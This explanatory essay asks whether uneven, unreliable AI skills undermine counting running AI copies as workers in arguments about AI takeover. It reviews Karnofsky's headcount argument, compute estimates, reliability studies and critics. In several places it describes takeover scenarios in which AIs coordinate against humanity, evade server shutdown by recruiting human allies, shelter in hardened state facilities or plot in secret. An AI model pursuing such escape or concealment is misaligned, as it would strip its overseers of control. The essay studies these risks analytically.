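# Whether uneven and unreliable AI skills undermine counting AI copies as workers

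## The argument from numbers and the objection to it

The headcount argument holds that AI systems of roughly human ability might seize control of the world from humans if enough of them acted together. Many other arguments about AI takeover involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Software is cheap to copy, so whoever owns one human-level system can run a great many copies at once. Critics object that an AI copy is a poor substitute for a person because its skills are uneven, its errors build up over long work, it learns little on the job, and it tends to fail where other copies fail.

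A model is a program produced by a long, expensive computation called training. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, and many copies of the same model can run at once. Language models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He was formerly Director of AI Strategy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would win. He discusses why they might want to in other essays.

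He supposes that around 2036 a developer builds a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do (others call this a drop-in remote worker). Training such a system takes vastly more computation than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than a customer spends on using it. For the amounts he adapts a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors". He puts training at 10^30 FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer, and running one copy at 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

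10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years.

The developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. But it is only 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion.

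Karnofsky needs two further steps to reach a population of "billions or more". First, the copies do paid work, and the money buys or rents more hardware. Second, they research how to use hardware more efficiently, so that the same machines hold more copies, which then do more research. These steps are much less secure than the division above because they depend on how fast the copies could earn and invent, which Karnofsky himself says is hard to judge. If they hold, humanity faces something with human-like skills and a population comparable to its own, and he thinks that is most of what anyone needs to know. If humans tried to switch off the servers, he expects that a large population of AIs would find ways around that, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent property and machines for them.

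In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky allows that the developer might run fewer copies of a bigger model or more copies of a smaller one, provided that their total productivity is at least that of several hundred million human-like copies. The headcount is therefore shorthand for an amount of work. He also assumes from the outset, without arguing for it, that one copy is equivalent to one capable person.

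Karnofsky returned to the idea in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, which has a section on an "AI population explosion". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a developer can repurpose the resources that trained a model to run millions of instances of it. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from that passage. In January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" of 50 million people appearing around 2027, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-specialist, finds his conclusion plausible but does not regard hundreds of millions of copies as critical to it.

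### How to compute a headcount

Karnofsky counted copies of an imaginary system, and Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to do the same for OpenAI's real models in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Their unit is the digital worker, the amount of AI output equal to one human's working day on tasks the AI can do. They estimate how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day and divide by the number one human gets through in a day.

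They estimate daily output in two ways. The first uses hardware: OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day at realistic rates of use. GPT-5, then its main model, probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second uses message volume: ChatGPT was sending perhaps 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who reach the model through their own software, that makes about 20 trillion tokens a day. The combined median is 19 trillion.

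A person's daily output in tokens is much harder to estimate. Counting only speech and writing would miss most of the thinking, so Epoch uses an estimate of the speed of thought, 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5, so Epoch also uses data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for eight hours of work. Epoch also mentions an older method, which divides computing power by a guess at the computing power of the human brain.

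| What stands for one worker | Amount per day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Software tasks that GPT-5 can do | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A human brain at 10^15 FLOP per second | about 10^20 FLOP | about 100,000 |

Epoch uses the two token methods to estimate a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from how a worker is defined. In the table, the same company with the same chips has 100,000 workers or 80 million, depending on the definition. The abstract also gives a different figure from the text, "tens of millions". The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, but not for much more than that.

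The estimate's restriction to tasks that AI can already perform matters more than the width of its range. The 7 million digital workers are counted only on those tasks, and Epoch says outright that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. People can do many things that current systems cannot do with any amount of computing power. For those tasks, no number of tokens equals an hour of human work, so the conversion is meaningless. More hardware raises the number of digital workers but does not enable them to do any of those tasks.

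Another problem with counting tokens is that the count includes text the systems reread. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports August 2026 figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. More than 85 percent of the tokens in automated use there came from stored text that the systems were reading again. Converting that traffic into workers at 240,000 tokens a day would mostly count rereading.

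### Why a running agent is not yet a worker

Newer headcounts use agents as their unit. "AI agent" has no agreed definition (Fortune, 2025), but it usually refers to a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses a narrower definition that suits counting, in which an agent is one working copy of a model, meaning one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

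Their piece summarises an Epoch AI report of October 2026, which starts from a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Li and Bye use projected shipments of that memory between 2025 and 2027 to estimate how many top-end chips manufacturers could build, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on the most capable current models. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works 40, so these agents would supply the hours of roughly 140 to 700 million employees. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

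Karnofsky's 300 million copies also run without a break, so the comparable figure is the 33 to 171 million agents. His number is roughly two to nine times as large, though he assumed a date about nine years later. He also counted only the copies one developer could run on the computing power behind a single model, while Epoch's estimate covers hardware from the whole industry, some of which may still be waiting for data centres. Even so, a shortage of copies does not look like a lasting obstacle, because capacity is growing quickly. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of installed chips to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The figure for agents rests on calculated capacity, however, and a check with the model Kimi K3 on one leading chip reached only about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian-language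 report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

None of these figures measures work done. Artificial Analysis, on its *All articles* page, describes a hardware test of "concurrent agents" that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a machine can serve at an acceptable speed. The quality of the code does not affect the score. Li and Bye also say that they compare only hours and that the quality of the work varies. They calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the working hours of 8 billion people. Moving from the most capable models to this inexpensive one multiplies the headcount at least elevenfold, so the headcount is a bad guide to strength.

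The number of people whose work one agent can match also depends on the task. In March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimated that one digital employee could match the output of 10 to 100 people in code and documents, but was no faster than one person at using ordinary desktop software. The best agent at the time succeeded on 72.7 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, about the same as humans at 72.4 percent, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. These figures are rough and already half a year old, but they show why a single conversion rate cannot be right for every job.

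### The objection in four parts

The contrast between code and mouse clicks is a mild case of jaggedness, in which an AI system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easier. Jobs consist of several tasks. If a system does nine parts of a job superbly but cannot do the tenth, a million copies cannot do the tenth either, and a headcount based only on the nine will not reflect that gap.

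Long tasks raise a different problem, which matters here because each of Karnofsky's copies works for a year. A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over thousands of steps, especially when a copy doesn't notice a mistake and builds on it. A system could therefore do each part of a job well separately and still fail to complete the whole job. This is why researchers measure time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

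People also improve at a job by doing it. They learn what the client really wants and which colleague to ask. A model's training normally ends before it is put to work, and each new copy starts with the same knowledge as every other, apart from any notes someone has given it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in an interview whether this kind of learning, called continual learning, is necessary at all. If it proves both necessary and achievable, the advantage could shift sharply from people to AI. Epoch notes that millions of copies that learned from their work and shared the results would accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do.

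The last part of the objection is that copies of one model tend to miss the same errors because they had the same training. Ten people who check a calculation separately have ten fairly independent chances of catching an error, but if one copy misses it, the others are likely to miss it too. So even where a single copy performs as well as a person, a thousand copies may be worth much less than a thousand people, at least in work that depends on someone noticing what the others overlooked.

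The objection does not defeat Karnofsky's argument as he stated it, because he assumed a system that can do whatever a remote worker can, which excludes any system with a crippling weakness. The objection does matter for real AI. Developers and commentators may well call a system human-level based on its average or best results long before it meets his assumption, and its owners could already be running hundreds of millions of copies by then.

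People who accept every figure above still disagree about what the copies would amount to. Some think copies can be counted as workers, because AI is on its way to doing whole jobs and its remaining gaps will close. Others think the count is misleading, because weak spots and shared failures keep a million copies from doing the work of a million employees. Still others think the comparison with employees is irrelevant, because an uneven system matters wherever it is strong, and great strength in a few dangerous fields might be enough.

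## The case for counting copies as workers

Karnofsky's argument applies only once someone has built a system that can do whatever a remote worker can, so most complaints about today's AI don't refute it. A model's failure at an ordinary office task in 2026 shows that nobody has built such a system yet, but the system could still be dangerous once built. People who count copies as workers can therefore argue that uneven skills delay the danger without removing it.

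In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, one of his 2024 Situational Awareness essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated how long uneven skills would delay full automation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He expected AI skills to be "uneven and peaky", so that a system might write code better than the best engineers and still have blind spots elsewhere. He also accepted that once 70 percent of a job is automated, the other 30 percent soon becomes the bottleneck. But he thought developers would automate the rest within a few years. On his slower schedule, AI with blind spots speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 around 2026 or 2027, and full automation speeds it up tenfold in 2028 or 2029.

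Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar date from newer evidence in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Both forecasts extrapolate from recent progress, and an unexpected obstacle could delay this by many years.

### What the conditional takes for granted

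On the conditional reading, present AI failures don't refute the argument. Karnofsky assumes what critics dispute, that a copy can do a person's work, so the step from copies to workers is true by definition. The argument as a whole still makes a claim that could be false, because such a workforce might fail to coordinate or to keep its servers running. But it contains no evidence that real copies will ever be workers.

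It also leaves open whether a system at merely human level will ever exist. Aschenbrenner expected that by the time an AI's worst skill reached human level, skills that are easier to train, such as coding, would already be far above it. If so, the first system to meet Karnofsky's assumption will be superhuman in several fields, and 300 million "workers" will be an underestimate. That makes Karnofsky's conclusion more likely, but it undercuts his aim of showing that AI could defeat humanity without being much more capable than people.

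*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's essay, notes that the essay does not define "human-level" by listing tasks. It cites unpublished notes by Ben Garfinkel, who objects to the term because people vary in their skill at language, mathematics, art and much else. Read literally, "anything a human working remotely could do" is a standard that no remote worker meets, since nobody can do every remote job.

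### How skilled each copy is supposed to be

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an earlier Situational Awareness essay, Aschenbrenner described the drop-in remote worker, an AI that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software, and works alone for weeks to finish a big project. He wrote that the models of 2024 knew nothing about the company, like a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes earlier. They could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, while months of work would take millions. They also could not use a computer as a person does. He expected developers to fix all this by the end of 2027, though he warned that his error bars were large.

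Two of those gaps have since narrowed greatly. Agents now match people's success rate on the OSWorld test of computer use. Clark cites METR's time horizons, which at a 50 percent success rate rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, though this is still well short of weeks of dependable work.

Aschenbrenner also had a reason not to judge the future AI workforce by what companies get out of current models. Companies have to rearrange their work around the gaps in these models' skills, which they wouldn't have to do for a drop-in AI worker. He thought such a worker might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the earlier models, so the economic effect would come in a jump. This is plausible but hard to test in advance, because disappointing results today are compatible with it.

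His headcount was about 100 million researcher-equivalents, which he asked readers to imagine as copies of Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who led the work on the first GPT models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sets a similarly high standard for "powerful AI". He defines it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, though not necessarily all, with every tool available to a human who works virtually.

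Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a more detailed count for AI 2027, a scenario that follows an imaginary leading AI company through that year. He assumed the company would use 6 percent of its computing power to run automated researchers.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, per copy | Assumed skill | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | Superhuman coder | 4× |
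| Second | 400,000 | 290 | Superhuman coder | 10× |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50× |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | Superintelligence | 2,000× |

Over the year, the number of copies doubles and their combined token output rises less than fourfold, but the speed-up of research rises 500-fold. Almost all of that growth has to come from skill. Dean warns that this part of his forecast depends heavily on the rapid progress in the scenario. His summary also gives about a million copies for the end of the year, while his table gives 600,000. The copies' skills are uneven even at the start of the year, when he rates the model as a superhuman coder but a median human researcher overall.

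These counts also depend on how fast people think. Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens a minute. Epoch's estimate of 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, would reduce his 100 million researchers to 20 million. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at 600 words a minute and would reduce the count to about 12.5 million.

The research non-profit Forethought states the assumption more explicitly. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. By the time such AI exists, the computing power that trained it could probably run copies equivalent to "millions of top-notch human researchers", if each copy matches a top researcher. Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks the number of people behind today's biggest AI innovations may be only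 in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

Forethought then explains how the proviso could fail. The first systems to match experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts. Such a system could do any remote job, and so meet Karnofsky's condition, without supplying nearly as many workers as he estimates.

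Forethought expects falling costs to close this gap. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take ten doublings, or about five years. If automated research cut the doubling time to a month or two, as Forethought thinks possible, it would take 10 to 20 months. But that faster pace partly depends on the large research workforce that wouldn't exist until the gap had closed.

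Tests of AI research skills suggest that no single figure for skill per copy is right yet, because the best agents are far ahead of a person at one part of AI research and about half as good at another. Clark describes a task in which a model must make the training code for a small language model run faster. A human researcher needs 4 to 8 hours to make it four times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. In PostTrainBench, which Clark also describes, agents train small models further to improve their scores on various tests. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent that month, against 51 percent for versions tuned by the AI companies' own researchers.

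### Advantages that a headcount misses

A headcount can also understate how much work the copies can do. They work without rest, and their owner can run fewer of them at higher speed. Aschenbrenner calculated that his 100 million researcher-equivalents could be a million copies working at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in under four days. When each step of a task depends on the one before, one fast worker is much more useful than a hundred slow ones.

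Situational Awareness argues that a company would train and onboard one excellent AI researcher and then copy it, whereas hiring and training 100 million people would be an enormous job in itself. The copies would also avoid office politics and could share what they learn. But copying an AI copies its weaknesses too, so the value of the copies depends on how good the original is at the whole job.

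The cost of a given level of skill keeps falling too. At Forethought's doubling time of six months, the same hardware can run four times as many equally skilled copies after a year. Forethought also cites an informal analysis which found that the amount of text a dollar buys from models of equal performance doubled about every 3.6 months from late 2021, or grew roughly tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. However, developers often use such gains to build a better model instead of running more copies of the old one, so the number of copies of the best model may grow much more slowly than these rates.

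Results do not grow in proportion to the number of copies. Even Aschenbrenner expected a millionfold increase in research effort to make AI progress only about ten times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that copies and experiments compete for the same chips, so running any copies makes sense only if their ideas are better than those of the best human.

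That conclusion is too strong if copies do more than supply ideas. Aschenbrenner says colleagues at AI companies agreed that most projects could cut their computing power by a factor of 3 to 10 by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. Copies that did this work might save more computing power than they used. The objection is also weaker outside AI research, since a copy that writes phishing emails or trades shares has no large experiments to wait for. But it does show that a researcher-equivalent measures effort, which may not produce results.

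### Uneven people and working organisations

Human workers are also uneven and unreliable, and they still count as workers. They forget instructions, misjudge colleagues and make mistakes when tired, yet companies full of them build aircraft and run hospitals. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* gives the example of investment banks, which function even though many employees answer to two senior bosses, different departments pitch similar products to the same client, and middle managers spend much of their time settling turf wars.

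An organisation does not need most of its members to be brilliant. Clark argues that AI research advances mainly through unglamorous engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. In May 2026 he thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he expected that even fairly uncreative systems could advance the field, though more slowly.

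This comparison shows that a worker can be fallible and still be worth counting, but not that this holds for every kind of fallibility. Organisations cope with human weaknesses partly because those weaknesses differ from person to person, so a manager can give the accounts to someone who is good with figures. If every member of staff is a copy of the same model, they all share its weaknesses, and the manager cannot work around them by reassigning tasks.

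Organising the copies would also be a large task. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* imagines a manager at a trading firm who suddenly receives a million new staff and has to write their job descriptions and build a hierarchy. A million surveillance drones might be fairly easy to direct, but even a thousand knowledge workers need careful organising to do things in the right order and stay out of each other's way. The paper allows that research may be easier to divide than other office work, and that more capable AIs could supervise the others. Supervision by AIs has begun in a modest way. Clark notes that one agent in a product such as Claude Code can already direct several others.

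The same reply suggests that copies might cooperate better than people do, because near-identical systems could predict one another well and so avoid the waste of human rivalry. But it notes that further training for different jobs might make the copies diverge, and that people don't understand each other especially well despite their long shared evolution.

### Takeover without hundreds of millions of copies

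*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts the need for such numbers partly because of timing. Its author expects the first owner of human-level AI to have a lead of only six months to two years. Hundreds of millions of artificial researchers might produce many inventions in that time, but most would still need prototypes, factories, regulatory approval and customers. A new drug, for example, takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market. Karnofsky's growing population of copies depends on income, much of which could arrive too late.

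The author thinks rivalry between states is a more likely route. The United States and China might use AI militarily and protect it in hardened sites with their own power supplies. The AIs would then have a base safe from shutdown without recruiting allies, because governments would have built it to keep out foreign spies and missiles. In that case, the AIs' access would matter more than their numbers.

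The geopolitics is speculation from 2022. But if the route is plausible, showing that a million copies are worth far fewer than a million employees helps critics of the headcount less than they might hope. The scenario doesn't require enormous numbers of AIs, though it keeps Karnofsky's assumption about skill, since its AIs can plan over months or years, understand the people who supervise them and work together in secret.

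## The case that the count misleads

Anyone who counts copies as workers has to assume something about how skilled each copy is. Critics think that real AI systems fall short of that assumption in ways that extra copies can't repair. They make the argument in pieces, but together the pieces come to this:

1. A worker's value lies in finishing whole jobs.
2. Whole jobs need many skills used together, often over weeks.
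3. Current AI systems lack some of those skills or cannot sustain them for that long.
4. More copies of the same system lack the same skills.
5. A headcount therefore overstates what the copies could do.

The claim that a worker's value lies in whole jobs is conceptual, because it is about what "worker" should mean in a count. Someone could reject it and count piecework, as Epoch does with its digital workers, but the total would then no longer be comparable with a number of employees. What jobs require and what current systems can do are empirical questions, and the answer to the second changes with every new model.

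All copies of an AI lack the same skills, almost by definition, because they run the same model. But a group can sometimes do what none of its members can do alone, by dividing the work or checking it, and only experiments can show how far copies of one model manage this. Even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't establish whether a headcount is too high by half or by a factor of a thousand.

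### Why counting people works

If an accountant can prepare a company's tax return, her employer can assume that she can also add up a restaurant bill and notice when a page is missing. A count of accountants is informative because each one brings many ordinary skills like these that nobody has measured.

Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026) that people who are good at one task are often good at similar tasks, but that the same is not true of AI. She describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. Every model tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Mitchell also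 quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said last autumn that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Anyone who counts Epoch's 7 million digital workers as 7 million people is making the inference Mitchell rejects, that a model which can do certain tasks is also competent at all closely related tasks, as a human programmer would be.

The experiments Mitchell describes in detail mostly involve older systems. Besides the Apple study, she cites GPT-4, which did much better on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 than on later ones. She also cites a 2018 program for classifying skin lesions, which had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. These examples show that a system can score well despite a strange gap in its abilities, but not how large such gaps are in the models of 2026.

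Mitchell also reports that some scholars go further and think AI systems are less like individual people than like a library, a market or a bureaucracy, which give people access to knowledge that others have built up. On that view, asking how many workers a model amounts to is like asking how many scholars a library amounts to. The comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions but is much less convincing for an agent that edits files and makes bookings, because libraries don't do those things.

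### Passing the exam and doing the job

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later, AI has not replaced any radiologists and there is a shortage of them. She thinks such forecasts go wrong partly because developers test AI on separate tasks, such as classifying medical images. In most jobs, a person also has to understand how the tasks relate and adapt when circumstances change.

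In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University generalize this point, arguing that people often mistake progress in AI methods for progress in useful applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, the test for practising law in the United States. But lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan noted in slides for a talk. The exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which is a language model's strength, and too little to practical skills that are hard to test.

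The newsletter AI as Normal Technology makes the wider claim that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Developers have to turn a new capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. The newsletter predicts that this will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI systems. More copies of an AI do not make a regulator decide faster, and they add little value when both sides in a lawsuit use them to produce more paperwork.

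Narayanan and Kapoor still held this position in 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they argue that the slowest part of research may limit the pace of the whole. The piece describes two research papers written by AI agents, both of which expert reviewers rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are known for taking a particular side in this debate and that two papers is a small sample. They have also said that they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to improve AI. This concession is significant because Clark and Aschenbrenner expect AI to take over that research within a few years.

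### Skills that come and go

A system can have a skill without being able to use it reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded.

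One of their measures is outcome consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. It scores 0.36 with four successes and 0.04 with three. The measure therefore distinguishes a missing skill from an unsteady one. This matters for a headcount because more copies won't help with a task the system always fails, but they might help with one it sometimes completes, provided that somebody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

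Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions, which is a milder form of the fault in Mitchell's kiwi example.

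Recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a supervisor needs to know which answers are wrong, and on GAIA the models' stated confidence had not become noticeably better at showing that.

This is fairly good evidence that current systems cannot sustain their skills. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and that others might define reliability differently. Neither benchmark involves weeks of work. But the study includes recent models, so its results are not limited to older technology.

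How much unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. If a person must check every copy's work, the number of available people limits the number of useful copies, and a count of copies alone will be far too high.

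### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, where 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. In *New Paper*, a post announcing an early version of the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent working alone where mistakes have very serious consequences would need three to five nines. They admit that if their own trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't believe the trend will continue that way, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

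Andrej Karpathy reached the same view through leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. He explained it to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. After a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, he thought the technology was nearly ready, but more than a decade later he still considered the problem unsolved. He said a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine, and each further nine, such as going from 90 to 99 percent, takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in five years.

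At that pace, each nine takes about 20 to 30 months. An agent that now succeeds 90 percent of the time would need roughly three to five years to reach 99.9 percent and seven to ten years to reach 99.999 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since office work may not progress at the speed of driving. Karpathy's rule also concerns the work each nine takes, not the time. If AI systems take over much of the engineering, as people who count copies as workers expect, the same work could take far fewer months.

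Patel objected that self-driving developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree. He added that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to change and deploy than anything physical, but he thought the models still had many gaps. He also compared production software to driving, because a single software mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

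Karpathy said that people should think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and that by this standard the agents of 2025 "just don't work". He complained that they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what someone told them. Patel also considers this failure to learn a serious obstacle. The OSWorld results show that the complaint about computers is now out of date. Karpathy estimated that solving the remaining problems would take about a decade, which he said he based on intuition and 15 years of watching predictions fail.

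His remarks on driverless cars also show how a count can mislead. He thought remote operators were helping the cars more than passengers might expect, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. If he is right, a thousand cars with no one in the driver's seat have not replaced a thousand drivers, because remote operators still do some of the driving.

### How large the discount should be

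The evidence above supports the moderate objection that millions of copies could accomplish a great deal, but much less than the same number of people. It does not support the stronger objection that they would accomplish little, and none of these critics defends it.

Mitchell accepts that AI can greatly assist or even replace human intelligence in some fields. Karpathy uses coding agents every day and calls himself optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they aren't AI sceptics and that they expect larger effects on jobs than many economists do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the AI they foresee is too close to AGI to be called normal. The closest Mitchell's essay comes to the strong version is a 2022 remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone will never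 approximate human intelligence. But that remark is about intelligence, and a system could fall well short of human intelligence and still do a lot of work.

Nobody in this group says how large the discount should be. Mitchell reports that Kapoor and Narayanan think it is impossible to forecast whether AI will be able to automate particular jobs, because no test can reproduce the messiness of the real world. That is as good a reason to distrust any confident discount as it is to distrust a headcount. Members of the group also disagree about how long the problem will last. Karpathy thinks it is solvable, while the policy researcher Helen Toner has argued that AI skills may stay uneven.

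Even a very large discount might not be reassuring. If Karnofsky's 300 million copies were each worth only 1 percent as much as a person, they would still equal 3 million workers, more than all the personnel in the US armed forces. But no single percentage would be right, because the discount might be close to zero for writing code and 100 percent for a task the system cannot do.

### From employment to takeover

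Most of this criticism is about jobs and the economy, so applying it to AI takeover is an inference. Karpathy fears that AI will leave humanity powerless, but he pictures people pushed to the margins, as in the film *WALL-E*. Narayanan and Kapoor do write about safety, but they base their optimism mainly on the view that people can keep AI under control even without giving it the right goals. They say that readers can accept their economic argument and still reject that view.

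The economic obstacles are a weak defence against takeover. A company that wants to sell medical AI has to satisfy regulators and persuade hospitals to change their routines, but AI systems trying to seize power would not seek regulatory approval. The obstacles would still slow the growth in the number of copies that Karnofsky expects paid work to finance.

A takeover plot that had to stay hidden for months might require more reliable AI than an ordinary office job does, because copies plotting in secret could not ask a person to check their work, and one conspicuous mistake could expose the plan. But an attacker can look for a plan that avoids the tasks AI does badly, whereas an employer needs those tasks done too.

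## The case that uneven systems matter wherever they are strong

Someone can agree that AI copies make poor employees and still worry about large numbers of them. On this view, a system that fails at half of an office job could be decisive in the fields where it excels, if success there is enough.

In *On Jagged AGI* (2025), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick described how AI often failed one particular brainteaser although it could solve much harder ones. He didn't know whether the best models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, were AGI, but he thought they could count as "Jagged AGI". By this he meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often took human expertise to tell where they worked. Although Mollick was not writing about takeover, if he is right, AI can have large effects well before it is dependable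 enough to replace an employee.

### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when one strong contribution is enough. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), he considered public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available to everyone, X, was the sum of what each member contributed. Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are possible. If x₁ to xₙ are the separate contributions, then:

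- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

If each household builds its own stretch of a flood wall, the lowest stretch determines how well they are all protected. The result depends instead on the best contribution when several laboratories look for a vaccine, and poor candidates do no harm. Many real cases lie between these extremes, and Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls them "weaker link" and "better shot" situations.

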